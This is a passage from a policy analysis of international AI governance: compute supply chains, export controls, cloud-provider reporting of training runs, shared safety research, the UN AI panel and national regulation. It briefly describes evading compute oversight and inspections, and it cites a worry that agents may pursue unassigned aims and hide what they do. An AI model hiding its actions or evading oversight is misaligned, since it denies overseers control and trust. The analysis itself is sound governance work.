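| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the chip | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea, United States |
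| Chip design | Nvidia, with over 60 per cent of all AI compute, followed by Google and Amazon | United States |

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that this chain is narrower than the one for nuclear materials. Many of its steps have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

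### Why compute is not a commons

States that share an ocean fishery need quotas, or they may ruin the stock, because nobody owns the fish until a boat lands them. Chips have an owner from the start, who can refuse to sell or rent them. Heavy use this year does not reduce the number that factories can make next year, so a shortage raises prices but does not damage future supply. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre in Cambridge, lists the ability to exclude users among four properties that make large-scale compute a useful point of control. The others are that compute is detectable, quantifiable and made by a concentrated supply chain.

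The standard argument for managing a common resource therefore does not apply. Dependence on foreign suppliers is a better argument for international rules, though a weak one on its own. Most countries buy their airliners from Boeing or Airbus and still regulate aviation adequately. Dependence becomes a problem when a supplier's government decides who may buy. In 2022, for example, Western sanctions cut Russian airlines off from new aircraft and spare parts.

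Five countries that are not American adversaries had a milder version of this experience with AI chips in November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a rule from the US Commerce Department's export-control office, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The stated reason is a higher risk that the chips will end up elsewhere. The office gave no notice and took no comments before issuing the rule, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the exporter files reports, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). An American-owned data centre in Malaysia can therefore get chips on easier terms than a Malaysian-owned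 one.

A state that supplies chips can also affect their price. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. Buyers are likely to bear part of that charge. Renting computing power instead of buying chips can also expose users to foreign law, because the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American statute, lets American authorities demand data from American cloud companies even when the data is stored abroad. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins conclude more generally that a state can probably enforce its own AI rules more easily if the compute is on its territory.

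The dependence is partly mutual. American companies cannot make their best chips without TSMC, and TSMC cannot make them without ASML's machines, so Taiwan and the Netherlands have some bargaining power. Most countries have nothing comparable. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests that such countries form "compute coalitions" to pool computing resources and expertise, and cites the EU's AI Continent Action Plan as an example. A coalition can use its chips more efficiently and bargain as a larger customer. But its members would still buy from the same suppliers, so pooling would reduce the harm from a cut-off but not prevent it.

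On the fourth question, these states mostly cannot protect themselves. They would gain from a treaty that guaranteed supply. The supplying states already have the control they want and would lose a source of influence by signing.

### Renting compute and buying chips

Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits in internationalising the oversight of compute providers, but lower or mixed benefits for chip distribution. Both policies concern the same chips, but states have different interests in each. Every state that hosts data centres has some interest in knowing about a dangerous training run. Its main worry is that customers will leave if it is the only one that asks questions, and joint rules remove that worry. With chip distribution, the sellers' governments want to preserve their lead and revenue, while buyers want a plentiful supply that nobody can cut off, so an agreement would mostly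 benefit one side at the other's expense.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, set out how oversight of providers could work. They compare providers to banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and block some payments. Applied to a training run, the scheme has five steps:

1. Before renting out a large amount of compute, the provider checks who the customer is.
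2. It records how many chips the customer uses and for how long, which it already needs to know for billing.
3. From this it calculates the total number of operations, and from the pattern of use it estimates whether the customer is training a model or running one.
4. If a training run passes a set threshold, the provider reports it to the government.
5. The government compares the report with what the developer has declared. If the developer has broken the rules, the provider limits or ends its access.

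The provider can do all of this without reading the customer's code or data, but then it cannot tell what data the customer is training on or whether the customer has run a particular safety test. Two other gaps are harder to close. A developer could split a run among several providers so that each sees only a part below the threshold, and a government would notice only if it combined their records. Several of the largest developers also own their data centres. Heim and colleagues want the scheme to cover them too, but these companies would then be reporting on themselves, and the government would lose the independent source of information that made the idea attractive.

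Heim and colleagues used President Biden's Executive Order 14110 as their test case. The order told the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. They proposed extending these requirements to domestic customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

They also wrote that success "hinges on its multilateral adoption". The damage a single holdout does depends on how many chips it hosts. A widely used threshold for extra scrutiny is 10²⁶ operations in a training run. An Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, one chip contributes about 3 × 10²¹ operations over 90 days, so the run needs about 32,000 chips. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that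 Stanford HAI counts worldwide. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes an Nvidia count of some 86,000 chips in servers at the sites of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. One medium-sized company in a country outside the scheme could thus host a run that meets the threshold. A run ten times larger would need 320,000 H100s, and far fewer countries could host that unnoticed.

The states that supply the chips can respond to a holdout by refusing to sell to it. The American rule of November 2026 works somewhat like this. Until then, Chinese companies could remotely use advanced chips that they could not import (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*). Exporters now need a licence to supply foreign data centres that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.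 Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens to impose import restrictions and tighter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion.

The United States has extended a form of provider oversight to much of the world without a treaty, which suggests that such oversight doesn't require one. But the rule is designed to identify Chinese customers, not dangerous training runs. It would not catch a reckless developer based in California or Paris, and it gives foreign governments no right to see what American authorities learn. The main host countries would need a common threshold and a duty to share reports in order to find dangerous runs regardless of who conducts them. A dozen countries with large data centres could probably arrange this among themselves, provided that chip suppliers kept other countries from becoming havens for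 such runs. China would have to be one of the dozen, because American suppliers have little left to withhold from it.

### What export controls have achieved

American controls on AI chips have changed direction several times since 2022.

| Date | Change | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Controls on all advanced chips with certain characteristics | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Wider and stricter controls | Tighter |
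| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules | Tighter until July, when the government relented |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200, in place of a presumption of denial | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips going to data centres that rent significant compute to Chinese companies | Tighter |

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the January 2026 change in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. In May, the Bureau (2026) reminded exporters in its guidance that they also need licences to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

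The controls are only partly unilateral, because the United States needed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chip-making equipment too. That restriction may matter most in the long run. Without the best lithography machines, China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC can. For now, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's individual chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's. Some of this gap would exist without export controls, since Nvidia had a long head start, but Huawei's earlier chips depended heavily on parts from TSMC and South Korean memory makers that it can no longer buy freely.

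Smuggling has offset some of the effect of export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI.

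The controls have held back Chinese hardware much more than Chinese models. Chinese chips lag by three to four years, while Chinese models lag by four to five months on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks. Smuggled and rented chips explain part of the difference, and Chinese developers have also learned to get more out of limited computing power. The controls seem fairly successful at keeping China from running as many AI systems as the United States, but they have done much less to keep it from gaining particular dangerous abilities.

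Supporters of the controls fear that new sales will undo these gains. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that large exports of the H200 could significantly erode American advantages. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that opposed selling China a more advanced chip, the B30A, forecast that the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 under a complete export ban with no smuggling. If the United States allowed B30A sales, the forecast was less than 4 times as much. No government has achieved a ban that complete, so the real difference would be smaller.

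China would probably be building its own chip industry under any American policy, though perhaps less urgently without export controls. The usual objection to the controls is that they push China to do without American chips, and Huawei does expect its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). But Beijing has encouraged the switch itself, and it restricted imports of the H20 after Washington had allowed them again.

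### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield proposes using control over chips to give states a reason to accept joint rules. The plan has four parts, which could develop from existing policies over years or decades.

First, national governments would require developers to give notice of frontier training runs, protect their models from theft, submit to data-centre audits and pass independent tests before release. Companies that refused could not assemble enough chips for a frontier run. Second, an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would harmonise these national regimes, check that they work, and promote research and access. Third, under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose regimes the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Fourth, the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs together in a public-private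 partnership.

The Secure Chips Agreement bears most directly on concentration. It would give importers a known set of conditions that secures their supply, which they lack under export controls. A similar but weaker scheme has already failed. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which offered advanced chips to buyers and countries that would accept certain safety and security measures, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The United States alone set the terms. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, never enforced it, and formally removed it in November 2026. Importers have good reason to prefer a treaty to an offer that one government can withdraw, but the episode also suggests that the US government values its freedom to change the terms.

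Belfield's agreement would also need a way to locate chips. Belfield would start with a registry that gives every advanced chip an identity, then add random audits and, later, features built into the chips. The United States may take a first step for its own purposes. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was negotiating as part of the annual defence bill in November, would require exported chips to have a mechanism for detecting diversion. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, spotted a weakness in the version that a House committee passed in March. That version lists periodic inspections as one option, but an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips beforehand. Nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits for this reason.

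The incentive is weakest for China. It can import few advanced chips legally, so it would gain a lot from certified access, but it would have to let inspectors into its data centres and trust the United States to keep selling. The allied partnership in the fourth part would make that trust harder to establish, because China would see it as a project to win the race. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the partnership's last phase, which is probably the wrong order if the purpose is to stop a race between the United States and China.

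### Cheaper training and heavier use

All these schemes assume that dangerous AI takes a great deal of compute. Belfield accepts that they would be "much less motivating" if scaling stopped working, or if developers no longer needed giant data centres because algorithms had improved or training could be spread over many sites.

Training a model of a given ability takes less compute over time. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Similar scores on a few tests do not make the two models equal, and training compute does not fall in exact proportion to model size, but the direction is clear. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, a run that takes 32,000 H100s today would take about 400 after four years, too few to stand out in a registry or to a cloud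 provider. A threshold lowered to keep up would soon cover universities and ordinary businesses.

Compute rules therefore delay the spread of an ability without preventing it. They remain useful at the frontier, where developers use each gain in efficiency to build more capable models. Belfield expected the largest training run possible by 2030 to draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, which would be hard to hide. A government that knows what the newest models can do also has time to prepare before others can copy them.

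The growing use of compute to run models causes a different problem. Most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI. A training run usually needs many chips working closely together for weeks, whereas copies of a finished model can run in many small data centres at once. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from running a model. Reinforcement learning requires a model to produce huge numbers of answers, so much of the work looks like ordinary use to a provider, which undermines the third step of the reporting scheme.

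Compute rules cannot catch small-scale misuse, because no provider could pick out a job as small as GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range. But a state that wanted to run millions of agents, for research or for war, would still need vast numbers of chips. For an agreement between rivals, a limit on chips may therefore be more durable than a threshold for training runs, because it restricts how much AI each side can use, regardless of which models it has or how little compute it used to train them.

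## Which benefits of AI depend on countries acting together?

Most of the benefits people expect from AI do not require an agreement between countries. A company that wants to write software faster can buy a model from abroad, and so can a tax office or a hospital. How much the buyer benefits depends mostly on how it uses the model. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, describes an AI tool that has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. The tool saved patients' sight because clinics were already there to treat them.

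The panel also describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey. Pupils who used an ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in mathematics practice than pupils without AI, but did worse than them in a later assessment. An AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127 per cent and reduced the later shortfall. Ministries of health and education control these conditions, so a treaty would add little.

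Four other benefits might depend on cooperation. One is a transfer, in which the giver hands over something it could have kept, such as money or chips.

| Benefit | Kind of good | Could one rich state supply it? | What is in short supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research and shared evidence | Mostly public | Yes, but probably too little of it | Independent research and developers' own data |
| Common tests and standards | Public (methods) or club (secret questions, recognised certificates) | Methods yes, mutual recognition no | Difficult, realistic tests and tests in neglected languages |
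| Access for countries without compute or skills | Transfer | Yes, if it chose to | Electricity, trained staff and a dependable supply |
| AI work on problems no market pays for | Mostly public | Often, if others provide data | Data from poorer countries |

### Safety research as a global public good

Countries are tempted to free-ride on safety research because its results, such as a method for detecting deception in AI models, can protect people in countries that paid nothing towards them. Blomquist and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, add that governments may hold back on safety research for fear that a rival will spend its own money on offensive AI instead.

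The available spending figures are consistent with an undersupply of safety research, but they don't prove it because they don't show how much would be enough. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) estimates that for every $400 invested in AI capabilities each year, about $1 goes to philanthropic research on AI safety and security. This estimate excludes safety spending by governments and developers, so the full ratio must be less lopsided. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts American public contracts and grants for all kinds of AI at $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, compared with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone.

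Even so, the United States might pay for some safety research by itself. It produces about a quarter of world output. If it also receives a quarter of the benefit of that research, it gains from any project whose worldwide benefit is more than four times its cost, even if no other country contributes.

But a country in this position stops spending too early. Suppose that spending *x* on research is worth 40√*x* to the world. The world does best by spending 400, for a net gain of 400. A country that receives a quarter of the benefit stops at 25, because each further unit would cost it more than it gets back. The world's net gain is then only 175. A country that receives 1 per cent of the benefit adds nothing to the 25, since another unit of spending would be worth only 0.04 to it.

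Whether 175 is adequate depends on how difficult AI safety turns out to be. If modest research makes powerful models safe, one or two rich states can pay for it. If useful results take far more work than any one state would fund, the research requires cooperation in the strict sense.

Treating safety as a global public good also has disadvantages. Blomquist and colleagues worry that it could blur the responsibility of the few developers and governments with the most control, and that companies might invest less if everyone expected them to give away their results. Casper and Mindermann (2026) give another reason not to focus only on research. They write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. The agent break-ins of 2026 largely fit that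 description, and national law can provide the incentives.

A further difficulty is that safety research can make AI more capable, which Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. This makes models less likely to give harmful answers and also more useful. A better understanding of how a model works internally may help an overseer find hidden aims, but it may also help a developer build a stronger model.

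Blomquist and colleagues think some safety work can be separated from capabilities, such as tools that detect harmful content, plans for responding to incidents, and shutdown mechanisms. They consider other work closely tied to capabilities, including research on aligning models with human intentions and improvements in reliability. Evaluation frameworks can fall in either group, depending on how much AI reasoning they need. Because safety and capability work overlap, developers can present ordinary capability work as safety work, and a state in a race may have good reason to withhold a result that would make everyone safer if it would also help a rival catch up.

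### What rival states can share

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025). In their paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, they identify four ways in which joint research on AI safety could harm a participating country:

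- it could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere;
- it could help the rival more than the country itself;
- it could expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in the power grid;
- it could give the rival an opportunity for sabotage.

They then consider these dangers in four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main danger | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security, or a partner plants a hidden flaw in the checking system | Easier to share |
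| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | States promote standards that favour their own companies | Easier to share |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers for safety research | Partners use them to build more capable or harmful systems | Harder to share |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of hacking ability | Testers reveal how to get more out of a model, or what a country's defences lack | Harder to share |

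Verification is easier to share because it mostly confirms claims a party has already made. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let one another photograph their territory from the air, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing AI verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make sabotage harder to hide.

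Evaluations are more sensitive because testers try to get the best performance they can from a model. Telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. Rivals could still work together on less sensitive evaluations, such as tests for false or biased content, or on the basic science of testing.

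The ranking covers the risks of sharing but not the benefits. Protocols are safe to share largely because they codify what the parties already know, so the parties may also learn the least from them. Verification is probably the more valuable of the two easier areas, because rivals cannot hold each other to a limit on AI development without it. Each rival would also have more reason to trust a method it had helped design.

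Researchers already cooperate more than their governments do. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, though most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, all in a personal capacity.

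Casper and Mindermann argue that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn often serves every party at "little to no competitive cost", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. This is too optimistic for parts of their own agenda, such as harder tests of offensive cyber abilities and studies of how much AI helps would-be makers of biological weapons, because both could reveal dangerous methods. Rivals could more easily exchange reports of serious incidents, which are also on the agenda, while keeping the details of these tests and studies to themselves.

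### Shared evidence and the UN panel

A race to develop advanced AI is harder to stop when one country considers the technology much less dangerous than its rival does, and shared evidence could narrow that disagreement. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI by consensus in August 2025. Its members include scientists from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, who do not represent their governments. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. It may assess evidence but not prescribe policy, and its mandate excludes military AI.

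A single rich country could have supplied much of this evidence, and Britain already had. Its science ministry led the first international report on the safety of advanced AI, with 30 countries taking part. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs that report, also co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel cites the report's 2026 edition for several of its main findings. The panel may do more to get the evidence widely accepted than to add new science, because a government that would dismiss a British report as partisan has less reason to dismiss the work of a body it helped to create.

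That acceptance is fragile. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies lose authority if they fail to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy. Salvaggio (2026) thinks the panel has already made a political choice by defining AI in a way that leaves out the people who design and train the systems. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, he argues that this definition could weaken accountability in policies based on it. But he credits the panel with stating elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main causes of harm.

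Annual assessments are also slow compared with AI progress. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. The panel's next annual report will inform UN talks in May 2027, according to the UN's page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*. If that pace held, leading AI systems could by then complete such tasks about three to six times as long as in July 2026.

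Short briefs can fill some of the gap. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published an assessment of the July attack two months after Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it. According to its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel's deeper worry is that agents trained as they are today may pursue aims nobody gave them and hide what they do.

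The panel depends heavily on what companies disclose. Its July report notes that government experts mostly receive only the test data that developers choose to share. The panel cannot make an American company open its records, but American law can, and so can European law if the company sells in Europe. National regulators may therefore have to obtain the most important evidence before states can share it.

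### Common tests and standards

Test questions for AI models are free to copy, but publishing them can make them less useful, because a model can memorise the questions and answers during training. A high score is then weak evidence of the model's abilities. A public test is therefore more like a fishery than a pure public good, because use depletes it. To prevent this, testers increasingly keep their questions private, which makes a good test a club good, available only to people they trust. Everyone can still share the methods, such as how to run a test and report the results.

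A single country can supply methods for testing AI. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has used British and Singaporean testing software in a pilot exercise, and Bucknall and colleagues note that neither package came from international cooperation. Difficult tests in which an AI agent must act in a realistic environment are scarcer. The UN panel reports that they cost more to build than question-and-answer tests, and that few organisations have invested enough in them. They also become too easy as AI improves, which has already happened to the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range. Friendly countries could save money by building such tests together, but any of the richer ones could afford to build some alone.

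Certificates that several countries accept are club goods too. Chatham House argues that common evaluation methods would spare developers, especially in poorer countries, the cost of proving the same thing to each regulator. A start-up in Nairobi may struggle to pay for two certificates, let alone the twenty that Google could pay for. But a country can accept foreign tests even if others don't accept its own. Since 2024, for example, Britain's medicines regulator has relied on approvals by certain foreign regulators to speed up its own decisions. Countries need an agreement only if they want acceptance to be mutual, as exporters do.

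Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety rules for nuclear power, aviation and food began at national or regional level and later became international. AI standards could develop the same way. At the UN talks in Geneva in July, Costa Rica suggested a modest first target for 2027: shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. Chatham House supports this target.

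The case for countries working together is strongest for testing AI models in neglected languages. According to the UN panel, machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The harm from such a mistake falls on local patients, and their own health ministries could test for it if they had the means. But the panel also finds that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. An attacker anywhere could exploit this by translating a request into one of these languages, so leaving them untested puts all countries at risk. Countries would need to share the testing because no single institute has staff who speak thousands of languages.

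### Access for countries without compute or skills

The UN panel's figures for 2025 show how few countries build advanced AI.

| Measure | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models produced | 59 | 35 | 13 |
| Share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% | 15% | 10% |

Many countries are also poorly placed to use or regulate AI. A quarter of the world's people are offline. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions about governing AI.

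A rich state can pay for computing time and teachers abroad without a treaty. The United States launched a comparable aid programme against HIV, PEPFAR, in 2003, and the State Department credits it with saving about 25 million lives. But aid from a single donor depends on that donor's politics. When the American government froze foreign aid in January 2025, clinics in several countries had to close or cut services. A joint fund, such as the Global Fund on AI that the UN Secretary-General has proposed, could be more dependable because one donor's withdrawal would not end it.

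The models themselves are becoming easier to access without any international agreement. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability.

The fairness argument for sharing access is that poor countries bear many of AI's risks and receive few of its gains, so rich countries owe them help. Blomquist and colleagues compare this with climate negotiations, in which developing countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their growth, and governments adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". If the argument is right, each rich state ought to give a share of the help, but it could do so without the others, so the argument does not show that cooperation is required.

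Countries may also require access to AI in return for joining a safety agreement. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, but kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology and were promised help in developing it. Countries that gave up the freedom to publish dangerous open-weight models could reasonably ask for something similar. Access would then depend on cooperation because it was part of the agreement, whether or not rich states already had an obligation to provide it.

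More access to AI may achieve little by itself. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, says in a UN statement that the benefits of AI "land where institutions, skills and data already exist". Around 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. The panel adds that even factories with electric power took decades to become clearly more productive, because their owners first had to redesign them around electric motors. A donor might therefore do more good by paying for power lines and teachers than by giving away chatbot credits. Development banks can finance both without an agreement on AI.

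This doubt is less convincing for tools adapted to places that already have working services. Health workers in Rwanda responded well to an AI application that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, and studies in Kenya found that similar support in English improved outcomes. The workers needed both their own skills and a suitable tool.

Countries that want to build frontier models need to cooperate more than those that only want to use AI. The UN panel thinks that development now takes so much data, money, computing power, energy and talent that countries may have to form coalitions. A small rich country that wants a frontier model independent of the United States and China almost has to cooperate with others, while a poor country that wants better crop forecasts can manage with an existing model and ordinary aid.

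### Problems that no market pays for

Some of the most valuable uses of AI have no paying customer, and developing them can depend on countries sharing data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. The company made these predictions freely available, and over 3 million researchers now use them. A single company could develop AlphaFold only because laboratories in many countries had shared their data through the Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures that scientists have been filling since 1971.

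Forecasting hunger also depends on information from many places. The UN panel describes AI platforms that track food security in more than 90 countries, using data on climate, conflict and the economy. Families at risk of hunger cannot pay for forecasts, and a forecast helps them only if somebody acts on it. Evidence from 12 countries suggests that when early warnings triggered help such as cash payments, households ate better and had to sell fewer of their assets. A single rich state can finance a forecasting system, but the American aid freeze of 2025 took the US government's famine-warning network offline for months.

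Money alone is not enough to obtain data from other countries. In early 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization (WHO), objecting that foreign companies used them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011, WHO members agreed that countries would share samples of flu viruses with pandemic potential, and that companies using the system would contribute money, vaccines or other benefits.

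AI for neglected diseases, crops and languages may run into the same objection. According to the UN panel, more than 1,000 languages have the digital and social foundations for inclusion in AI systems but remain unserved. Developers need recordings and texts from the people who speak them, just as they need medical data from places where a neglected disease is common. A government that expects foreign companies to keep all the profits has the same reason to refuse as Indonesia did. Developers may then have to agree to share the benefits to get the data, though sometimes the agreement need only be between one developer and the few countries that hold the data.

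## Which AI problems can national regulators handle?

A government can usually act alone to protect its own job applicants, patients or schoolchildren from AI, because the system reaches them through a local organisation, which lawyers call the deployer. The deployer may be a bank, a hospital or a school, and it has premises, money and often a licence that it could lose in the country where it uses the system. By contrast, a developer that needs medical data from abroad has to bargain with the governments that control the data.

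| Problem | Who is harmed | Whom a national regulator can reach | How a foreign developer might escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in hiring and lending | Applicants | Employers and lenders | Barely, since its customers would stop buying |
| AI in medicine and schools | Patients and pupils | Hospitals, doctors, pharmacies and schools | By offering an app directly to the public |
| Chatbots used by children | Children and their families | App stores and developers with local users | By running a website from abroad |
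| Data privacy | People whose data the system uses | Companies with local customers or assets | By collecting data without having either |
| Copyright | Authors and publishers, at home and abroad | Companies that offer the model locally | By training where the law allows it |
| Job loss | Workers, sometimes in another country | Local employers | By booking its profits elsewhere |

### Why local enforcement usually works

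The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup, a company that hired Americans to teach English online to students in China. The commission said the company had set its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. In 2023 iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle. The company could not ignore American law because it needed American tutors.

Lenders are even easier to reach. In 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts obtained $2.5 million from Earnest, a student lender, over an AI model that she said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. She could have brought the same case if Earnest had bought the model from abroad, because a lender is legally responsible for its own decisions. A deployer that has to pay for its supplier's mistakes will also demand better tests or switch suppliers, so the rule affects developers the regulator never deals with. Detecting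 the bias is harder, because rejected applicants seldom see how others fared, but a treaty would not make that easier.

Schools choose the products their pupils use in class. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* mentions an agreement between Utah and ElizaChat, which makes a mental-health app that schools can offer to teenagers. A 2025 Utah law also limits what mental-health chatbots may do with personal information and requires them to disclose that they are AI, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

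When a child downloads a chatbot at home, no school or doctor supervises its use, so the regulator must deal with the developer. Italy's privacy regulator fined Luka, the American developer of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025, partly because Replika had lacked an effective age check. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, told the same regulator that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from the Italian app stores that week. Italians could still find ways to reach the service online, so a government that relies on app stores can greatly reduce children's use of a foreign chatbot but not end it.

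### Where countries want different rules

A common American test for bias, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, compares how often an employer selects people of different races. If a hiring tool accepts 60 per cent of white applicants and 40 per cent of Black applicants, the second rate is 67 per cent of the first, below the test's threshold of 80 per cent. An employer can run this test only if it knows its applicants' race. French law severely restricts collecting such data, because many in France think that official racial categories encourage discrimination. A single international test would therefore have to override one country's idea of fairness.

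Countries also disagree about how to balance the interests of authors and developers. Japanese law generally lets developers copy works for data analysis unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. American courts decide case by case whether copying is fair use, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

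Developers can escape copyright law more easily than employment law, because they can choose where to train their models. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over an image generator, but dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the model itself was not an infringing copy. A government that dislikes this result can make lawful training a condition of selling a model in its country.

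A permissive rule can also hurt foreign authors, who have no vote in the country that adopts it. The Berne Convention, a copyright treaty of 1886, deals with part of this problem by requiring each member to protect foreign authors as it protects its own. Japan, for example, cannot protect Japanese novelists from AI training while denying American novelists the same protection. The treaty still lets countries choose some of their own exceptions, and AI training probably needs no more international agreement than this for now.

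In medicine, AuntMinnieEurope's *One tool, many rulebooks* (2026) describes radiologists in the EU and Dubai using the same AI tool under different rules. Dubai has health-data rules and AI policies, but no equivalent of the EU's mandatory logs or turnover-based penalties. The developer has to learn both sets of rules, but neither authority's choice affects the safety of the other's patients.

### Utah's trials of AI prescribing

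Utah has gone unusually far in letting AI treat patients. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to relax a state rule for one company for up to a year, and can extend the agreement twice. The agency responsible for the rule must also sign it.

The company Doctronic began the first prescribing trial in October 2025. Its AI system renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs, and in the first stage a physician reviews every case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the disputed recommendations, which raised the share accepted by at least one physician to 97 per cent. The system referred the patient to a physician in the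 other 28 per cent of cases, and reviewers thought almost a third of these referrals were too cautious. The results are encouraging, but the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

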